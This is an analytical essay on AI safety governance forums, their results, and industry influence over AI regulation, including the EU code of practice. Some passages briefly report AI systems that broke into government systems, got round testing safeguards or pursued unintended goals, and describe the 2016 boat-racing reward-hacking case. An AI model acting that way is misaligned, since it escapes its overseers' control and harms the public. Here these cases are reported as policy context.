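AI Safety Connect (AISC) held its first meeting in February 2025, alongside the Paris AI summit. It held its second at the UN that September, co-hosted by Singapore, Canada, Brazil and the UN Development Programme. Electronics Media's *AI Safety Connect advances the discussion around AI risks* (2025) gave an expected attendance of about 100. Speakers at the second meeting promoted the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the campaign for international bans on certain AI uses and behaviours.

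AISC held three events at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. About 250 people came to the main day, which had nine panels, according to Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026). Developers of safety tools also gave live demonstrations of systems for evaluating models, testing products for risks to children, and modelling risk. One of the smaller workshops, on "unacceptable" AI risks, was meant to identify red lines that governments already share. AI Safety Connect (2026) listed nine speakers for it, including the head of Japan's safety institute and officials from Denmark, Brazil and Singapore. None of the nine worked for an AI developer, although developers would have to comply with the red lines.

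AISC ran the second event, an evening for industry, with the consultancy DGA Group. There, Hodes criticised the commitments that companies had made at the official summit a few hours earlier. He said that promises about usage data and multilingual tests did not address how companies make safety decisions or who holds them to account. Lokmat Times' *AISC, DGA Group convene industry leaders to address frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google DeepMind and the American testing centre all sent speakers. The founders closed by asking companies to work towards a shared language on safety, to let governments outside the great powers help write standards, and to bring "a commitment, a pilot, or a metric" to the next conversation.

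The third event was a panel of ministers and heads of international bodies. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, used an example from aviation to explain how science becomes policy. A very large aircraft such as the A380 creates so much turbulence that the next one must wait before taking off. A minister can't guess the safe gap, so someone has to research it, simulate it and test it in tropical storms. Airlines then have trouble if every country chooses a different gap. AI standards need similar research, testing and international agreement, which take much longer than holding a panel.

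AI Safety Connect names four supporters for the New Delhi programme: the Minderoo Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, the Future of Life Institute and AISTOF, a fund for AI safety projects. People from the first three had prominent roles on stage. Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, called for regulation in an opening address. Eileen Donahoe, Sympatico's founder, moderated the ministers' panel, on which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued for slowing the leading laboratories down. All three are reasonable choices, but the programme was not a neutral sample of opinion.

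#### The closed dialogues

AISC also holds closed meetings. In October 2025 it ran a two-hour pilot in New York for up to ten people, mainly safety researchers, evaluators and red teamers. According to the invitation, AI Safety Connect's *AI Safety Frontier Lab Coordination Workshop* (2025), participants would not represent their employers and should discuss methods, not proprietary details. One session was to cover what makes cooperation between laboratories work, and another how to define and verify red lines.

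These terms make it easier for a company's engineers to attend, since its lawyers have less to worry about. They also mean that no one attending can promise anything on a company's behalf.

In New Delhi, AISC held further closed dialogues on shared responsibility for safety, this time with senior industry leaders. Miailhe said on 20 February that AISC would publish the results "soon", but more than nine months later it does not appear to have done so. There may be a good reason, such as a participant objecting to the draft. But those dialogues were the part of the programme most likely to contain something new, because the companies' public positions were already well known.

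Confidentiality alone doesn't explain the delay. The Future Society held two closed sessions at its 2025 roundtable, one of them on a shared understanding of unacceptable risks, and still covered the event in *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (February 2026).

#### The fourth meeting

AISC returned to UN headquarters in September 2026 to hold a meeting called "Governing at the Speed of AI", and invited about 300 people. The Manila Times attended online, and its account, *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), is the fullest public record.

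The main subject was the danger of AI systems that pursue goals humans did not intend. Yoshua Bengio warned that cybersecurity and human monitoring are necessary against such systems but not enough. Haoliang Xu of the UN Development Programme brought up the summer's break-ins and objected to how people describe such events. If a human entered a government system without permission, Xu argued, "we would not dismiss this as unexpected behavior", and there would be an investigation with legal consequences. Xu wanted somebody to be held responsible and the events to be called breaches, a word that suggests a culprit rather than a research finding.

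Michael Sellitto of Anthropic wanted companies to warn one another about vulnerabilities and odd model behaviour before these turn into serious incidents. Participants discussed a safe harbour for companies that report early, since a company that has only some of the facts may otherwise wait for legal review before reporting. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, compared independent evaluation with financial auditing. Jerry McNerney, a Californian legislator, described a bill to set up independent evaluation groups protected from government interference and capture by companies. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, argued that countries where people use AI should help set the safety requirements, as well as countries that build it.

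#### What AI Safety Connect can take credit for

AISC has met as often as it promised and drawn ministers, leading scientists and several of the largest developers. Some of this information comes from AISC's own publicity, and both New Delhi articles in Lokmat Times came from an agency feed and carried a notice that no editor had reviewed them. But independent reporters covered both UN meetings. NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, an Indian government post, confirms that the ministers' panel took place, although it doesn't mention AISC.

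Evidence that the meetings changed anything is much harder to find. Some of the achievements that speakers described were the work of other organisations. Mathias Cormann, for instance, told the ministers' panel that 25 organisations in nine countries had reported on how they manage AI risks under a code of conduct that the G7 began. The OECD runs that reporting scheme, and AISC only hosted the panel where he described it.

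Hodes said in New Delhi that the word "safety" kept being dropped from the summits' titles and that AISC's goal was to put it back. By that measure the New Delhi programme failed. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) concluded that the official summit had moved away from safety and towards spreading the technology, and the summit's declaration omitted frontier AI. A small non-profit could hardly have overruled the host government, so this failure is weak evidence about the quality of AISC's work, but it does show how little a well-attended event alongside a summit can affect the official text.

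The best candidate for AISC's influence on governments is an appeal, led by Finland and Norway, for mandatory testing of frontier models, shared incident reports and work towards international verification. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission among the appeal's supporters. Finland's foreign minister had spoken at AISC's UN meeting a year earlier, and the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, had spoken at its New Delhi meeting.

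This is suggestive, but the summer's AI incidents are a simpler explanation for the appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) refers early on to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities, so those incidents were at least part of the motive. The fourth AISC meeting can't have produced the appeal, since speakers there were already discussing how many countries had joined it. At most, the earlier meetings introduced some of the people involved.

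### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The members fund it, and their executives help run it. Crampton, for example, was both a director of the forum and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer when she spoke at AISC's second meeting.

The Forum's work on thresholds is mostly consultation. Chris Meserole, its executive director, told the same meeting that the Forum works with members to identify levels of unacceptable risk, especially from biological and cyber dangers. It then publishes technical reports on the methods. The reports help members describe their thresholds in similar terms, but each company sets its own thresholds.

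The Forum members' information-sharing agreement of March 2025 is a more definite result, because six competitors could carry it out without waiting for a legislature. Outsiders have little way of knowing how often they use it, and it does not cover developers outside the Forum, such as xAI.

The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, it has more than $10 million from the four founding companies and philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, first administered the grants. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum now manages the fund directly. The Forum did not plan this, but an industry body now oversees grants for research into its members' products, and researchers whose findings embarrass a member might reasonably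 prefer an outside intermediary. The fund's total is only about what the American testing centre, itself badly short of money, receives in a year.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all belong to the Forum, but they are planning a separate standards authority. They evidently don't think a group for sharing research can also write and enforce rules.

### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is older and broader than the Forum, where developers talk among themselves. The Partnership has more than 100 member organisations, including universities, charities, media companies and AI developers, and it brings developers together with groups that often criticise them. Companies and foundations fund it.

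Partnership on AI mainly produces guidance, on subjects such as AI-generated media, the release of large models and, most recently, assurance. The documents take months of meetings to produce. Its *Policy & Partner UNGA Activities* (2025), for example, lists an all-day assurance workshop in New York in September 2025, five months before the Partnership's assurance reports came out. The Partnership also launched the AI Incident Database in 2020. Researchers still use it, making it one of the more durable products of any private forum in the field.

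The Partnership has had less obvious success in influencing its corporate members. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 because it had not seen the Partnership change the companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society regularly. Companies can remain members without following any of the Partnership's guidance.

The Partnership held its members' forum in Geneva on 6 July 2026, the day the UN's Global Dialogue opened there. Of the ten speakers listed in Partnership on AI (2026), only Google's head of human rights came from a technology company. The others included a global union leader, a Swiss official and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. The Partnership introduced two projects, a Responsible AI Action Registry and a Global AI Progress Report, and asked members to help shape them. A registry of what companies do would be useful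 if someone checked the entries.

The Partnership's chief executive also co-led a discussion at the official UN meeting. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) describes the risks as already at the door and the roadmap for dealing with them as already available. Co-leading the discussion gave the head of a private body a more direct route into an official process than a side event could, but no vote on the outcome.

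### Unofficial expert dialogues

Diplomats call talks between governments "track one". In "track two" talks, scientists, former officials and other experts from rival countries meet without speaking for their governments. They can explore ideas that no government is ready to propose, without embarrassing their governments if the discussion goes badly.

The best-known series of talks on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together senior Chinese and Western scientists. Its main organiser, the Safe AI Forum, says its mission is to drive global coordination that minimises extreme AI risks. The scientists first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England, then in Beijing in March 2024, where they proposed red lines on cyberattacks and weapons, and in Venice that September. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, was a partner for the Venice meeting. Unusually for such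 talks, the participants publish a short joint statement under their own names, so readers can see that a Turing Award winner from Beijing and another from Montreal agreed on the same wording.

A smaller meeting took place in Singapore on 3 December 2024. Concordia AI held it with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that the Singaporean government set up to promote AI testing, so it was not entirely private. More than 20 researchers and professionals from over six countries came. They heard how different jurisdictions test AI and then discussed in small groups how to identify, measure, reduce and monitor its risks. Concordia AI published a summary with some fairly specific points:

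- Formal testing standards may be premature, and it would be better for now to let several approaches develop.
- Institutions in different countries could build open sets of tests together, which regulators could then use to apply laws such as the EU's AI Act.
- Developers could allow only vetted users to reach a model's more dangerous biological knowledge.
- Regulators that punish companies too harshly for reporting incidents will get fewer reports. They could reward openness instead, for instance with better access to capital or membership of a group of trusted providers.

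The participants also found that views of AI risk around the world are "fundamentally compatible", although institutions in different regions emphasise different dangers. This is encouraging, but people who attend a workshop on consensus probably agree with one another more than their governments do.

### The rule against attributing remarks

The Singapore workshop and AISC's pilot both used the Chatham House Rule. Under it, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, whom the speaker works for, or who else was there.

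Suppose an engineer at an AI developer tells a closed workshop that her company skipped a test to meet a launch date, something she would not say at a public hearing. A safety institute official attending the workshop can afterwards ask every developer whether it has skipped that test, and an engineer from a competitor can check her own company's records. But the official can't name the company to a regulator, and the company's customers will never hear about the skipped test.

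The rule also makes a summary hard to weigh. The view that formal standards are premature is more interesting if it came from a regulator who had tried to write one than from a company that would have to comply. The Singapore summary doesn't identify which kind of participant held this view. The number of people is also unclear, since "some participants" could mean two out of 20 or nine out of 20. The summary includes a disclaimer that participants should not be taken to endorse all of it.

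BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that people at a closed gathering at the British High Commission in Ottawa feared the United States was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety. Few serving officials of an American ally would say that in a speech, so private remarks can be more revealing than public ones. But without knowing whether officials or campaigners expressed this fear, readers can't tell whether it reflects any government's policy.

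Conveners could remove some of this uncertainty without breaking the rule by publishing how many participants came from each sector. The Global Network Initiative, a non-profit that works on human rights in technology, reported in *Governing AI Together* that its 2026 gathering in Geneva brought together 180 people, including 70 from civil society, 19 from governments and 17 from industry. Conveners could also say how many participants supported each point, and whether the developers among them did.

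### The forums compared

| Forum | Who convenes | Who pays | Who attends | What it publishes | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Connect | Miailhe and Hodes, with partners | Foundations, an investment firm and a safety fund | Ministers, companies, scientists, non-profits | Programmes and press releases; no findings yet from its closed dialogues with industry | New contacts; no decision that can be traced to it |
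| Frontier Model Forum | Six American companies | The members | Members' staff, some outside experts | Technical reports | An agreement to share information, and research grants |
| Partnership on AI | A non-profit that five companies founded | Companies and foundations | Companies, charities, universities, unions | Guidance and reports | The AI Incident Database; uneven effect on members |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Safe AI Forum, with partners | Not clear; Berggruen Institute was a partner in Venice | Senior Chinese and Western scientists | Signed joint statements | A participant says governments have used them |
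| Singapore workshop, 2024 | Concordia AI and AI Verify Foundation | Not stated in its summary | More than 20 specialists | An unattributed summary | Further Concordia events in Singapore; no known effect on official texts |

### Whether the talk reaches official texts

Critics say such meetings produce only talk, while defenders say that ideas from them later appear in government documents. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, supports the defenders. It states that the consensus statements from Ditchley and Beijing "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". But it doesn't specify which negotiations or which clauses, and the source it cites is a paper proposing topics for American and Chinese experts to discuss.

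In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu and a professor at Tsinghua University, calls the dialogues' statements a "critical and credible source of references" for many governments' policies, including China's. Zhang is well placed to know what Chinese officials read, but he took part in the dialogues, so he is not a neutral source.

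Better evidence of influence would be an official document that cites one of the statements, or that repeats a distinctive phrase or number that first appeared in one. Timing alone is not enough. The Ditchley scientists warned of catastrophic risks two weeks before participants at the Bletchley summit did the same, but the British government had already published the summit's objectives in September. Participants in the Singapore workshop recommended joint international tests, but the network of safety institutes had run its first joint exercise the month before.

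It is also hard to credit one forum with an idea when the same people present it at several. In the week of AISC's fourth meeting, Yoshua Bengio also addressed a high-level UN Security Council meeting on AI. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, and Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risk. If governments adopt such a definition next year, the decision could plausibly be attributed to AISC, the scientific dialogues, the Security Council meeting or the summer's break-ins.

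Dismissing these forums as "only talk" is still too strong, because their effects can take years to show. Soviet and Western scientists began meeting privately at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons in 1957, and historians generally give those meetings some credit for preparing the way for arms control treaties, though they disagree about how much. Nobody could have demonstrated that effect a year or two after the first conference. A comparable idea in AI is protecting companies that report early. The Singapore participants raised it in December 2024, Cormann raised it in New Delhi in February 2026, and it came up again at the UN gathering in September 2026. It has gained more senior supporters each time, but few legislatures have acted on it.

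Private forums have had their clearest results where participants could carry out their agreements without anyone else's permission. The Frontier Model Forum's members controlled the information they agreed to share, and the Partnership on AI could build a database itself. Red lines and compulsory tests need governments, and so far the forums have mostly repeated their requests for them. AISC could settle part of the argument over such forums by publishing the results it promised in February and listing which companies came back with a commitment, a pilot or a metric.

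## Representation and industry influence

Participants in AI governance forums can influence what governments do next. The companies that AI rules would apply to get many of the invitations, partly because they know things that officials don't. People disagree about when their influence becomes regulatory capture, where rules serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

In George Stigler's classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, established firms seek strict rules to keep competitors out. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture more broadly, to include companies weakening or preventing a rule. Their definition requires both a policy outcome against the public interest and industry influence that caused it. This suggests testing for capture by asking whether the rule would have been different if the industry had not been present,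 and whether that difference is bad for the public.

Suppose a ministry plans to make developers report break-ins by their models within 24 hours, and the companies want 72.

- Engineers show the ministry that it takes two days to tell a break-in from a harmless fault. The ministry changes the rule to 72 hours and gets better reports. This is legitimate expertise.
- The companies press hard for 72 hours and the ministry keeps its 24. This is lobbying, and it failed.
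- Officials had already settled on 72 hours before the companies asked. This is honest agreement.
- Developers threaten to launch their products elsewhere, and the ministry gives in. Other targets of the same attack go unwarned for two more days. This is capture.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulatory capture need not involve bribery or other corruption, and that schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies also have interests that could sway an AI regulator.

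Both parts of the test are hard to apply. Nobody can rerun a negotiation without the companies, and people disagree about what is good for the public. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Investigators therefore look for indirect evidence. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*, for instance, compares the European Commission's proposals to loosen its digital laws with the positions of the companies that lobbied on them. A close match suggests influence, but officials may have wanted the same changes for their own reasons.

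### What experts and news reports show

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with specialists from government, research and civil society, most of them in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

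| Channel | Interviews that called it important |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, or steering which problems officials consider | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding and shaping academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. The majority worried about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. These are the opinions of a small group that the researchers selected, so the counts can't show how often companies used a channel or whether it worked. The interviews also predate California's SB 53, the White House accord and most other American measures that companies have since helped shape.

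In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) coded 100 news articles about the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances of 27 "capture mechanisms" and want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. But they state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Many of the instances involve the argument that regulation stifles innovation, which some people sincerely believe, so many might be lobbying or honest agreement rather than capture.

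### Who gets the meetings

Campaigners have used public records to count officials' meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) covers meetings on AI. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026) reports a later count of meetings held by the 13 European commissioners involved in simplifying EU law, which includes much besides AI. The table lists these counts alongside figures for Washington lobbyists, written comments and the Global Network Initiative's gathering in Geneva.

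| Channel | Period | Share from business or industry |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the European Parliament, meetings on AI | 2019–22 | 56% |
| The same | 2023, to November | 66% |
| Senior Commission officials, meetings on AI | 2023, to November | 86% |
| Washington lobbyists working on AI | 2023 | 85% |
| 13 European commissioners | 2025 | 84% (civil society 7.8%) |
| Written comments to US agencies on AI | 40 consultations | 27%, not counting trade associations |
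| Global Network Initiative gathering in Geneva | 2026 | 9% (civil society 39%) |

Business's share of participants is largest where officials choose whom to meet, and much smaller where anyone can write in or a non-profit draws up the guest list. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, but others can check its figures against the records it used. The bigger weakness of this evidence is that a meeting doesn't show that officials conceded anything. Businesses also want different things, since a publisher and an AI developer may lobby for opposite rules on copyright.

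*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 written comments, of which companies wrote 709, more than any other group. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, their comments should cite more evidence than those of other groups, but they cite less. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as companies did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

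Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone. However, they excluded submissions shorter than two pages, including more than 8,000 from individuals, so their method leaves out most ordinary people. A comment without citations can also be persuasive if its writer runs the system in question. Earlier research they review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final American rules. But in one study of 854 rules, when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Companies' advantage in AI probably lies more in private meetings than in public comments.

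### The EU code as a test case

Lobbying over the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is unusually well documented. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with LobbyControl, draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobby papers. Developers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, and 15 American companies made up nearly half of the invitation list. About 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops and, according to insiders, never received the minutes. In the larger meetings, they submitted questions in advance and reacted to speakers with emojis. Civil society did not get its own workshop until after the third draft, when officials said that only minor changes were still possible.

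Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesman denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity to take part. Google complained that other participants heavily outweighed developers. Google was right about the numbers, but a company in a small workshop can explain its position to the chairs in a way that a participant limited to emoji reactions can't.

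With the lobby papers, the capture test can be applied to one change. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it optional. This sequence makes industry influence likely, but the chairs also had a legal reason for the change. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can also discriminate.

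Whether the public lost by the change is also debatable. A defender could say that the Act deals with discrimination through its rules for high-risk systems, though a critic could reply that most of those rules do not apply yet. The chairs also partly reversed the change in the final code. The change therefore probably meets the first half of the test and perhaps the second, which is grounds for suspicion but not proof.

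The code can also be compared with the Act itself. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that early drafts of the code were watering it down. Another member complained that the code seems to exempt developers, in some circumstances, from the Act's requirement to keep records of their models' energy use. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* describes the inquiry that followed, which began in February 2026. A gap between a law and its code is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show who caused the gap.

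Developers also had leverage because signing was voluntary. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and a civil society participant told the investigators that an unsigned code would be "a joke". But Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* suggests that refusing carries legal risk, because ignoring the code could count as a lack of reasonable care in an American lawsuit.

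### Civil society inside and outside the room

Access Now joined the Partnership on AI hoping to help establish good practice and hold companies accountable for risks to human rights, but resigned in October 2020 after about a year. In its resignation letter, it said that the companies had not changed their attitudes and did not consult regularly. It also said that civil society had a shrinking role in the Partnership, and that the members disagreed so radically that their joint papers were of little use to Access Now, which wanted an outright ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance.

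The Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, replied that it worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*. Outsiders had trouble judging this claim because the Partnership seldom revealed which members had contributed to a paper.

The complaints about consultation concern unequal influence, and better procedures might have helped. They probably would not have settled the disagreement over facial recognition, because a forum that needs agreement between Facebook and a digital rights group is unlikely to call for a ban on a profitable technology, however fairly it treats them both.

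Staying in negotiations also has a drawback, because a group's presence makes the result look more legitimate. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the talks on the EU code. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would be even weaker without them, although one participant worried that officials would use their involvement to "rubber stamp" it.

Another response is to prepare more people to take part. In 2025 the Global Network Initiative and a research centre at National Law University Delhi launched a project called MAP-AI to give academics and civil society more influence at the New Delhi summit. Sengupta's (2026) briefing for the project, *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, explains the existing institutions and debates so that newcomers would not have to learn them at the summit. The organisers plan to publish what they learned. Whether governments adopted a clause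 that newcomers proposed would be a much better measure of success than how many newcomers attended.

Company executives have had more direct access to political leaders than civil society groups have. France invited the heads of AI companies to the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, a move Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce joined the leaders for a working lunch on regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. Civil society groups usually reach the G7 through the Civil 7, a coalition that gives the host government written recommendations. A few weeks after the summit, the International Telecommunication Union launched a commission of about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and other companies.

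None of this is capture by itself. The G7 leaders called for AI products that are safe for children by design, which means more work for the companies at the lunch. They did not mention the G7's own scheme for companies to report how they manage AI risks, but nothing connects this omission to the executives. But the lunch gave a few companies a chance to tell seven governments which problems mattered, and agenda-setting is the channel of influence that most worried the people Wei and colleagues interviewed.

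### Whose words

Companies can also set the agenda through vocabulary. In *Beyond the Buzz*, Keller (2024) argues that commercial institutions define most of the terms in AI and that busy politicians repeat them. On this view, "frontier" draws attention to the most powerful models and away from the cheap software that rejects job applicants. "Alignment" presents harm as a fault in the model that engineers can fix, though the mistake may have been selling the model to a police force. "Safety" can come to mean preventing disasters, leaving out surveillance and lost wages.

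Wei and colleagues' interviewees described something similar. An AI ethics researcher said that companies treat military and police uses as somebody else's problem. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have far more data than anyone else.

The reply is that the people who build these systems discovered some of the risks first. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The program drove in circles hitting the same targets, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race, yet it scored higher than human players. This was an early, clear example of a system pursuing the wrong goal, and the engineers needed a word for the problem. Wei and colleagues accept that people from industry often have real expertise, though the former staffer found that they mix useful information with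 whatever suits their employer.

People outside the companies that build AI systems also find problems with them. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs for identifying a person's sex from a photograph made errors on up to 35% of darker-skinned women and under 1% of lighter-skinned men. The companies that sold the programs had not published any such comparison. Academics and non-profits also worked on "alignment" before most of today's developers existed, so companies are not solely responsible for the term.

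The effect on policy is uneven. The EU code's four compulsory risks closely resemble those in developers' own safety frameworks, yet the American state reports that Migineishvili and colleagues studied never mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. If companies were trying to steer state legislators with the language of alignment, they had little success. Rules that use the vocabulary of severe risks have also imposed duties that some developers fought. A term's origin is therefore a poor guide to whether it serves the public. It is more useful to check which harms a rule leaves out because of the term, and whether another rule covers them.

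### Remedies

Governments can pay poorer groups to take part, as California has done in utility regulation since the 1980s. A consumer group there recovers its costs only if the regulator finds that it made a "substantial contribution" to the decision, so the regulator has to write down what the group changed. AI forums have no comparable record. Funding evidently helps groups attend without giving them equal weight. The European Union funds a few consumer, labour and environmental groups to work on technical standards, but they have no vote in the European committees. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found that the bodies that write AI standards are still heavily skewed towards industry.

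Publishing attendance and comments is cheaper. The counts of meetings and the study of American comments both depended on public records. During the talks on the EU code, the head of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants, did not get one, and wrote down names from her screen to look for allies. But most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough, and the European figures support that doubt. Business's share of parliamentarians' recorded meetings on AI rose from 56% to 66% although the records were public.

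The evidence for limiting moves between regulators and companies is stronger, though it comes from another field. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. One prominent example in AI is Cédric O, a former French digital minister who joined Mistral and then lobbied for looser rules in the AI Act. A complete ban would be a mistake, because state testing bodies need people who have built frontier models. Governments could instead make officials sell their shares in AI companies and bar them from lobbying former colleagues for a year or two after they leave. Such rules would also need enforcing. Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* says the Commission has not addressed the conflicts of interest that campaigners allege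 over its choice of envoy.

Reserved seats have the weakest record. Access Now had a seat at the Partnership on AI and left, and many civil society groups in the EU talks had only one or two people to follow the whole process. A seat is worth more if it comes early, since one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought the stage before anyone drafts a law was potentially the most important. When the Commission next revises the code, it could hold as many workshops for civil society as for developers, starting before the first draft, and publish the minutes of both.
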